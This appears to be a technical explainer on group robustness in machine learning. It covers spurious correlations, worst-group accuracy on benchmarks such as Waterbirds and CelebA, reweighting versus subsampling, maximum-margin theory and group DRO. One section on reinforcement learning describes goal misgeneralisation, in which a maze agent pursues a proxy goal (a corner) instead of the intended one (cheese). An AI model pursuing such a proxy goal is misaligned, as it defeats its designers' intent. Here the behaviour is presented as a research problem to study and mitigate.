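# Group robustness methods: reweighting the rare examples where spurious correlations break

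## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A machine learning model is group robust if it performs well on every part of its data, including small parts that hardly affect its average score. Most research on group robustness concerns classifiers, models that assign a label to an input, such as an object's name to a photograph. A classifier learns from correctly labeled examples, and in many datasets some feature accompanies the label without determining it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from earlier work. Most butterfly pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also show flowers. Neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

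A feature of this kind is a spurious attribute, and its link with the label is a spurious correlation. The feature that determines the label, here the insect or the state of the lungs, is the core feature. A model that relies on the spurious attribute does well where the correlation holds and fails on the examples where it breaks. Group robustness methods give those examples more influence on training.

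### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is therefore the spurious attribute, and the bird is the core feature.

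A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the 4,795 training images divide among them very unevenly:

- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 1,057 waterbirds on water
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land

The last two are the minority groups, small groups in which the usual correlation breaks. (Kirichenko and colleagues, and also Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print the same four numbers against the wrong groups, which would make waterbirds the commoner class.)

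Now take a classifier that uses nothing but the background and outputs "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It is right on both large groups and wrong on both small ones, so its accuracy on the training images is

$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} = \frac{4{,}555}{4{,}795} \approx 95\%.$$

All 240 of the background-only classifier's errors fall in the minority groups, where its accuracy is 0%. A second, hypothetical classifier that uses only the bird and errs on one image in ten, whatever the background, has an average accuracy of 90%. The background-only classifier has the higher average accuracy, even though it uses no information about the birds.

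The background-only classifier's weakness shows when the mixture of groups changes. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set and in the validation set, which is the data held back for choosing a model's settings. They did this because a random sample would have contained too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. The background-only classifier gets 600 of the 1,199 validation images right, no better than chance. When they report average test accuracy for Waterbirds, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so the average still reflects the skewed mixture.

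### Average loss and the worst group

Standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function $\ell$ gives each prediction a number that is larger the worse the prediction, and ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. Sorting the examples by group brings out what the average does. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and the model's average loss on them is $L_g$, then

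$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

The average loss weights each group by its size. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land have a weight of 0.730 and waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, misclassifying every waterbird on land adds about one percentage point to the average. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general problem with a car classifier. If nearly all the training photographs of cars show a highway in the background, nothing in ordinary training keeps the model from using the highway instead of the car.

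Real networks are less extreme than the background-only classifier because they also use some information about the bird, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is still large. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM on Waterbirds reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group.

To make such a gap visible, researchers score a model by its worst group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, define the worst-group error of a model $f_\theta$ as

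$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; g\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction differs from the label and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the error rate within group $g$. The maximum is taken over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of all groups. Worst-group accuracy is one minus this maximum, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the imaginary bird-only classifier 90%, the reverse of their ranking by average accuracy.

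Worst-group accuracy is a severe measure, but it is useful in practice because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any group proportions met in use. This guarantee holds only if the kind of examples within each group stays the same and the groups are defined correctly. A model can score well on all four Waterbirds groups and still depend on an attribute that nobody recorded.

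### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Three more datasets recur in this research. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the training composition of all four.

| Dataset | Label | Examples by spurious attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** (4,795) | | *water* | *land* |
| | landbird | 184 | 3,498 |
| | waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| **CelebA** (162,770) | | *male* | *female* |
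| | blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| | not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |
| **MultiNLI** (206,175) | | *negation* | *no negation* |
| | contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| | entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| | neither | 1,992 | 66,630 |
| **CivilComments** (269,038) | | *identity mentioned* | *none mentioned* |
| | toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| | not toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to classify whether each person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, about 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men are, so blond men are the one small group. Because most women and most men are not blond, a classifier that used only gender would always answer "not blond" and reach 85% accuracy. Gender causes errors when a classifier combines it with other evidence, because it lowers the odds of "blond" whenever the face is a man's.

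MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used these words when they needed a contradiction. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with a negation word and 30% of the rest. Only about 7% of all pairs have a negation word, so the shortcut helps on a much smaller part of the data than the background does in Waterbirds.

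CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and white. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that don't.

The CivilComments groups come in two versions, so comparing scores requires knowing which one each paper uses. The table shows the coarse version, with four groups. The other version pairs each identity with each label, which gives 16 groups. These overlap, since a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to the groups for both. Jo and colleagues count 1,003 training examples in the smallest of the 16, toxic comments that mention another religion.

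Small groups also make worst-group accuracy a noisy measure. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that supplies the 16-group version of CivilComments, reports results from repeated ERM runs on that dataset. Average accuracy was 92.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with a standard deviation of 3.6. A difference of two or three points between methods on one of these benchmarks may mean very little.

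### Group labels

Computing worst-group accuracy requires a group label for each test example, which records the group the example belongs to. Training may require group labels too, and methods differ mainly in how many they need. The model never receives the group label of a new input, since that label would reveal the background.

The most demanding methods use group labels on all the training data. The Waterbirds labels need no annotation because the researchers chose the backgrounds. For CivilComments, an annotator has to read every comment and note each identity it mentions, and Liu and colleagues cite this expense as their reason for seeking a cheaper method. LaBonte and colleagues add that privacy or fairness concerns can rule out collecting such labels.

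Labeling groups only in the validation set takes less work, because that set is usually much smaller than the training set. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 4,795 training images, while CelebA has 19,867 and 162,770. The designer trains many versions of a model without group labels, varying the learning rate or training length, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

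In the hardest case, there are no group labels anywhere. Methods described as working without group information often still need some. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, four of which ignore group labels in training, and stress that all of them still needed a validation set with group labels to choose the final model. Without those labels, a designer must use a substitute measure, such as accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels.

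### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the training data contain no correct answer for each input. An agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, numbers that a reward function computes from what the agent does and what happens next. An episode is one run from a starting situation to its end, for instance one attempt at a maze. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over an episode with later ones discounted:

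$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Standard training maximises the average of this quantity over the training episodes, much as ERM minimises an average loss, and rare episodes count for as little as rare photographs.

A proxy goal calls for the same behaviour as the designer's intended goal in most training episodes, but not in all situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 95 mazes out of 100, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always runs to the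 corner averages 0.95 and earns nothing in the other five mazes, unless it happens to cross the cheese on the way. These figures match those of the background-only classifier.

In new mazes, such a policy behaves worse than if it wandered aimlessly. The mouse still navigates skilfully, but to the wrong place, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this to the shortcuts that classifiers learn, except that here the shortcut is a goal.

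Diverging episodes correspond to the minority group. These are training episodes in which the intended outcome and either the reward or a usual proxy for it require different behaviour. For example, only mazes with the cheese outside the corner count against the proxy goal of reaching the corner, because when the cheese is in the corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese.

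The parallel holds only if the reward is correct in the episodes where the proxy and intended goals diverge. A gull on a bamboo background still has the label "waterbird", so extra weight on that image pushes a classifier toward the bird. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, but the methods depend on labels in the minority groups being mostly right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume that the reward follows the intended outcome in the diverging episodes, and they concede that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the designer's reward function gave the mouse a reward for reaching an empty corner, giving that episode more weight would strengthen the proxy goal.

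## Fixed weights and subsampling, and why large networks can cancel the weights

The simplest way to give minority groups more influence is to multiply the loss on their examples by a fixed number. These weights work as intended in a small model that cannot fit all its training data, but a large network that fits every example may learn almost the same solution as it would without the weights. In that case, discarding most of the majority examples can work better than giving the minority more weight.

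### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a way to estimate an average over one population from data about another. Suppose an example $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the data and $q(x)$ in the target population. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity behind the method. For any quantity $f$, the weight $q(x)/p(x)$ turns an average over the data into an average over the target:

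$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, f(x)\right] = \int f(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)].$$

For group robustness, the target is a population in which all groups are equally common. If group $g$ supplies a fraction $\hat p_g = n_g/n$ of the training examples, each of its examples gets the weight $1/\hat p_g$, and the group sizes cancel:

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\hat p_g}\,L_g(\theta) = \sum_g L_g(\theta).$$

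Apart from a constant factor, this is the average loss on the balanced population. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56 ≈ 85.6 and a landbird on land gets 1.37, so one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land.

The balanced loss is still an average. A model with no errors on three groups and a 40% error rate on the fourth has a balanced error of only 10%.

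### Reweighting, resampling and subsampling

Training can target the balanced population in three ways. Reweighting keeps the dataset as it is and multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight for its group. Resampling draws examples so that each group appears equally often, which in Waterbirds means repeatedly showing the network the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. Subsampling discards random images from the larger groups until every group has 56, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

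Reweighting and resampling behave differently under stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, with the step size set by the learning rate $\eta$. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that the two methods have the same average gradient but different amounts of noise. Let $a$ be a group's share of the target population and $f$ its share of the training data. In the formula for the gradient's variance, the group's squared gradient has the coefficient $a$ under resampling and $a^2/f$ under reweighting. For waterbirds on land, $a = 0.25$ and $f = 0.0117$, so reweighting raises the coefficient from 0.25 to about 5.35. About two in three random batches of 32 images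 contain no waterbird on land, and when one appears, reweighting multiplies its gradient by 21.

An and colleagues show what this noise can do in a model with one parameter and a loss curve with two valleys. The group responsible for the deeper valley makes up 60% of the target population but only 10% of the sample. Under reweighting, SGD stays near the bottom of that valley only if

$$(1-\eta a)^2 + \eta^2 f(1-f)\left(\frac{a}{f}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

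With a learning rate of 0.5, the left side is 1.30 under reweighting, and a run that starts beside the deeper valley soon jumps to the shallower one. Under resampling, the second term becomes $\eta^2 a(1-a)$, the total is 0.55, and the run stays near the deeper valley. A learning rate below one third would satisfy the condition for reweighting too. But in a second example, with straight-sided valleys, reweighting still led to the wrong valley at a rate of 0.12. Resampling also did better in the paper's experiments on regression, classification and off-policy prediction, a reinforcement learning task that estimates one policy's value from another's experience.

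### The maximum-margin argument

Weights settle trade-offs. A straight line fitted to curved data must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. An overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every training example, has no such trade-off to make. Losses are never negative, so for any positive weights

$$w_1\ell_1 + w_2\ell_2 + \dots + w_n\ell_n = 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \ell_1 = \ell_2 = \dots = \ell_n = 0.$$

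Parameters that bring every loss to zero are therefore optimal under every weighting. Usually many different parameter settings do this, and they give different predictions on new inputs. The setting that training reaches depends on the algorithm, and the algorithm's tendency to reach some settings rather than others is called its implicit bias.

In classification, the usual loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights could still matter along the way. Take a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ that predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The margin of example $i$ is $m_i = y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$. It is positive if the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss in common use, is very close to $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large. A weight $w$ on such a loss is equivalent to a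 shift of the margin:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

For $w = 100$, the shift is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so the weighted example needs a margin 4.6 larger than an unweighted one to reach the same loss. This is a large difference early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2. Once the other margins reach 500, the weighted example needs 504.6, which is less than 1% more.

Margins do keep growing if the data are separable, meaning that some $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up such a $\theta$ lowers every loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this growth leads. An example whose margin is larger than another's by 10 contributes only $e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000, as much to the gradient, so the examples with the smallest margins come to determine every step. The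 direction of $\theta$ approaches the maximum-margin direction,

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{MM}} = \underset{\|\theta\|=1}{\arg\max}\;\min_i\; y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i,$$

which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. No weights appear in this formula. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why with whole-number weights. A weight of 100 is the same as 100 copies of the example. The copies all lie at one point, so they leave the maximum-margin boundary where it was.

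Resampling by repetition has the same limit for the same reason. Subsampling does not, because it removes points, including some that may have helped determine the boundary. Removing a point is equivalent to setting its weight to zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no growth in the margins can make the resulting shift negligible.

The linear theory also implies that the effect of the weights fades extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that $\theta$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, and the smallest margin is roughly $\log t$. A weight of 100 produces a shift of 4.6, which is a tenth of that margin only when $\log t$ reaches 46, after about $10^{20}$ steps. By this theory alone, the effect of such a weight would last through any real training run.

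### Weights in deep networks

In deep networks, the weights lost their effect much sooner. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They gave the two classes relative weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs in the early epochs, but by the end that share had no clear relation to the weights.

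Networks trained with different weights also came to label individual images similarly. For each of the 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs from different random starting points. On average, 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among runs with the same weighting but different starting points, average agreement was 78%. Majority votes vary less than single runs, which raises the 82% somewhat, but the weights clearly did not have a large effect.

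Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the weights' influence, since the network could fit the wrong labels too. The weights also lost influence under Adam, a variant of SGD, although the maximum-margin theorem does not cover Adam.

Three common additions to training gave different results:

- An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored part of the effect. Byrd and Lipton attribute this to the limit it puts on the growth of the parameters, and so of the margins.
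- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, restored nothing. It doesn't penalise large parameters.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserved some effect in a residual network after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished when they removed it, and they had no firm explanation.

An L2 penalty is an awkward remedy because the effect of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty, which the importance-weighting formula doesn't specify.

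However, people stop training many networks well before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Practitioners usually fine-tune it for three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. These experiments weighted whole classes and had no spurious attribute in the data, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a network relies on the bird or the background.

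Subsampling did have a lasting effect on the cat and dog networks. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weights that should have cancelled the imbalance did not.

### Proofs for weighted training

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, put these observations on a mathematical footing. For a linear classifier on separable data, they prove that training approaches the maximum-margin direction under any positive weights within fixed bounds. What the weights change is the speed. After $t$ steps, the distance from the limit is at most proportional to

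$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ bounds the weights and $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|w)$ measures how far the weights $w$ are from $p^*$, a set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Extra weight on those hard examples can therefore speed up training, though it leads to the same place. If no boundary separates the data, the weights keep a permanent role, because they determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

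For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result. As an L2-type penalty shrinks to zero, the network's margin, adjusted for the size of its parameters, approaches the same maximum whatever the example weights. Two networks can share that margin and still differ in their predictions. The proof also requires a homogeneous network, in which scaling all parameters by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant. This rules out the bias terms that most networks have. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the corresponding theory of unweighted training to many non-homogeneous networks.

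Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that changing the weights during training often fails to avoid this result. Their analysis covers every method that minimises a weighted sum of the example losses, including methods that update the weights at each step. One such method is group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

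With a linear model and the squared loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to $\theta$. The weights change how much of each input is added, but $\theta$ stays in the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, that space contains exactly one solution with zero training loss, so every method that reaches zero loss from the same start reaches that solution. For wide networks, the difference between the outputs of the weighted model and the ERM model shrinks to zero as the width grows, at every test input within a fixed range.

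The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each example's weight settles at a positive value.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues for long enough to fit the data.
- The model is linear, or it is a fully connected network so wide that it behaves like a linear model on fixed features.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from this last setting may not transfer to ordinary networks, which learn their features during training. They also have no theorem for wide networks trained with the logistic loss and no penalty, because the parameters grow and the linear approximation stops holding.

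Under the squared loss, an L2-penalised model whose average training loss falls below $\epsilon$ gives outputs within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those of unpenalised ERM. A penalty can therefore preserve the effect of the example weights only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters when the penalty was 0.1, but at different ones when it was 10 and the training loss stayed above zero.

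### Model size and memorisation

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that models that cancel the weights tend to do badly on the minority, although they could do well if the maximum-margin solution happened to rely on the core feature. They trained models of increasing size with weights of $1/\hat p_g$. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The large networks had no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted classifiers to random combinations of features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 of these combinations, while models large enough to fit all the training data did no better than 42.4%. Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew.

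Their proposed explanation is that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. Memorising an example means fitting it through details peculiar to it, such as image noise, that don't help classify new images. Of the two hypothetical Waterbirds classifiers from the previous section, the one that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 minority images to reach zero training error, while the one that relies on the bird and errs on one image in ten has to memorise about 480. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorisation.

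Weights don't change how many images a network must memorise when it relies on the background or on the bird, but subsampling does. In the balanced set of 224 images, the background is wrong for half, so a network that relies on it must memorise 112 images, compared with only about 22 if it relies on the bird.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that let it memorise examples. The maximum-margin solution is the separating solution with the smallest parameters, and every memorised example makes the parameters larger. This increase grows with the number of minority examples if the model relies on the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on a noisy core feature. When the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and the spurious feature is almost free of noise,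 a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with or without weights. With no noise features, reweighting brings the error below a quarter.

The groups in Waterbirds are less imbalanced than the theorem requires, but the same pattern appeared in simulations with a 90% majority. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the large models levelled off at about 55%. When the simulated groups were equal in size, the large models did best.

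The most striking evidence for subsampling comes from CelebA, where the two models below have about the same average error even though one trained on only 3.4% of the images.

| Training on CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The comparison deliberately pairs each method with the model size that suits it, so size and method change together. A large network with reweighting would have performed far worse. These networks had no strong penalty on their parameters, which matters for the group DRO results in the next section.

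### Why discarding data can help, and what it costs

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a geometric reason why subsampling can help. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, and a larger class tends to have more extreme examples. Suppose that both classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and that the first has 1,000 examples centred at −3 and the second has ten centred at +3. On average, the largest of the 1,000 lies at about 0.24 and the smallest of the ten at about 1.46, which puts the boundary at 0.85. The small class then has an error of about 1.6%. Subsampling the first class to ten examples moves the boundary to zero on average, where either class has an error of about 0.1%.

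The benefit of subsampling depends on the tails of the distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling makes no difference if the examples are spread uniformly over an interval, because both classes soon have examples near its ends. They find the same contrast for imbalanced groups within balanced classes.

Recent theory adds a reason that concerns the start of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which one part learns the spurious attribute at a speed proportional to $2\alpha - 1$, where $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the data. This factor is 0.9 when the majority makes up 95% of the data and zero when the data is balanced. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) likewise predicts that discarding majority data slows the initial learning of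 the spurious feature in a two-layer network.

Balance is not always best, though. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. A two-layer transformer learned the general rule from 77% of random starts when the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, but from none when it agreed no more often than chance. Of eight two-layer configurations, six never learned the rule in this balanced setting, and the best did so in 10% of runs. The proposed explanation is that the network quickly fits the majority through the shortcut, after which those examples contribute little to the gradient and the exceptions dominate. In single-layer models, by contrast, more imbalance kept the network reliant on the shortcut. The experiments did not test reweighting, and tiny transformers may be poor guides to image classifiers, but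 the results count against treating equal groups as a universal target.

The obvious cost of subsampling is the lost data. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) suggests that the loss can be smaller than it looks. With imbalanced classes and few assumptions about the data, every algorithm has some problem on which its error exceeds the best possible by at least

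$$\frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear, so collecting more of them cannot remove this limit. But this is a worst case. Real majority examples may carry useful information about the core feature, such as what a gull looks like from behind, and subsampling throws that away.

The cost is clearer when the model is too small to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a linear classifier with $d$ features and $n$ examples, where $\delta = d/n$ is below 1. With normally distributed classes and the squared loss, the weight on the minority class that makes both classes' errors equal is

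$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta},$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the minority and majority classes. If the minority makes up 20% of the data and $\delta = 0.2$, the usual weight is 4 and this formula gives 7. As $\delta$ approaches 0.4, the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that point no weight makes the errors equal. The weights are not powerless in this range, but they have to exceed the ratio of the class sizes.

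Subsampling also equalises the errors of the two classes in this setting, but both errors are higher. It reduces $n$ while $d$ stays the same, which raises $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example. Stromberg and colleagues therefore favour weights when data are scarce and the model cannot separate them. With unlimited data, the two methods perform equally.

### Making the weights last

The shift of $\log w$ comes from the exponential tail of the loss, and Wang and colleagues changed the tail. Their loss falls like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins. With $\alpha = 1$,

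$$w\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m/w},$$

so a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin becomes. They prove that gradient descent on separable data then approaches a direction that does depend on the weights. The best weights in their analysis are larger than importance weighting prescribes. If one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, the weight should be close to $\tau^3$. With such weights and well-separated class centres, the error goes to zero as the data grow, while under severe imbalance the maximum-margin classifier keeps an error of at least one eighth.

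To test the loss, they trained networks past the point of 100% training accuracy on a 2% sample of CelebA, with 33 examples in the smallest group, and on an imbalanced set of cat and dog images. Weights had little effect with the cross-entropy loss but helped on both datasets with the new loss. The gap in test accuracy between the two weighted losses reached 9 percentage points, and larger weights helped further.

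The advantage narrowed when Wang and colleagues used early stopping, keeping the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on validation data. Both losses improved, and the new loss was still significantly better only on the cats and dogs. Early stopping works because it ends training before the margins grow large enough to cancel the effect of the weights. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) develops a theory of this effect in a simplified model that treats each example's features as free variables.

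Other losses require larger margins on smaller groups. Some add a constant to the model's outputs, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the limit of training. The constant shifts the margin, just as $\log w$ does. Multiplying the outputs by a group-specific factor does change the limit. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the maximum-margin theory to this family of losses.

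Weights that still affect the trained model can also be too large. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) study a model that fits every example and still reflects the weights. They find that the size of the weights determines a trade-off between average accuracy and robustness to the worst shift in the data.

The choice of weights can greatly affect worst-group accuracy in tuned training runs. Jo and colleagues compared two ways of computing weights from a reference set for Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, keeping the features, training procedure and tuning protocol the same. One used only each image's distance to its nearest neighbours in the reference set. The other used optimal transport, which matches two datasets and also accounts for how much of each lies in a given region. Both gave the minority groups more weight, but optimal transport gave them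 much more. Worst-group accuracy was 76.7% with the distances and 90.9% with optimal transport.

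## Group DRO: training against the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights during training, raising the weight of any group whose loss is high compared with the others. Fixed weights have to be chosen before training, when the designer doesn't know which groups the model will do poorly on. Sagawa and colleagues developed the usual version of group DRO in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. The method greatly improved worst-group accuracy in their experiments, but mostly when they also kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

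### The objective

ERM minimises the expected loss under one distribution, that of the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation considers a whole set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, the uncertainty set, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The result depends heavily on what the set contains. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, many of them will be implausible, and a model that guards against them all may be needlessly pessimistic. Group DRO uses prior knowledge of the spurious attribute to keep the set small. It allows only mixtures of the known groups, in which group $g$ has a share $q_g$ and the shares add up to one:

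$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

For any given model, no mixture is worse than the worst single group. Let $L_{\max}$ be the largest group loss. Replacing every loss in the sum by $L_{\max}$ can only raise the total, so

$$\sum_g q_g L_g \;\le\; \sum_g q_g L_{\max} = L_{\max},$$

and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group reaches this limit. With group losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, equal shares give a loss of 0.45, while putting everything on the fourth group gives 1.5. The objective therefore simplifies to

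$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta).$$

This is the training counterpart of worst-group accuracy.

### The online algorithm

The obvious way to minimise this maximum is to train at each step on whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, starts with equal weights, and changes them gradually. Each step has four parts:

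1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, each with the same probability, and pick a training example from it. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on that example.
2. Multiply the weight of that group by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step with the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

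The algorithm samples every group equally often, so the average gradient step is proportional to $\sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$. Training updates the parameters to lower the loss on the current mixture of groups and updates the weights $q_g$ to raise it.

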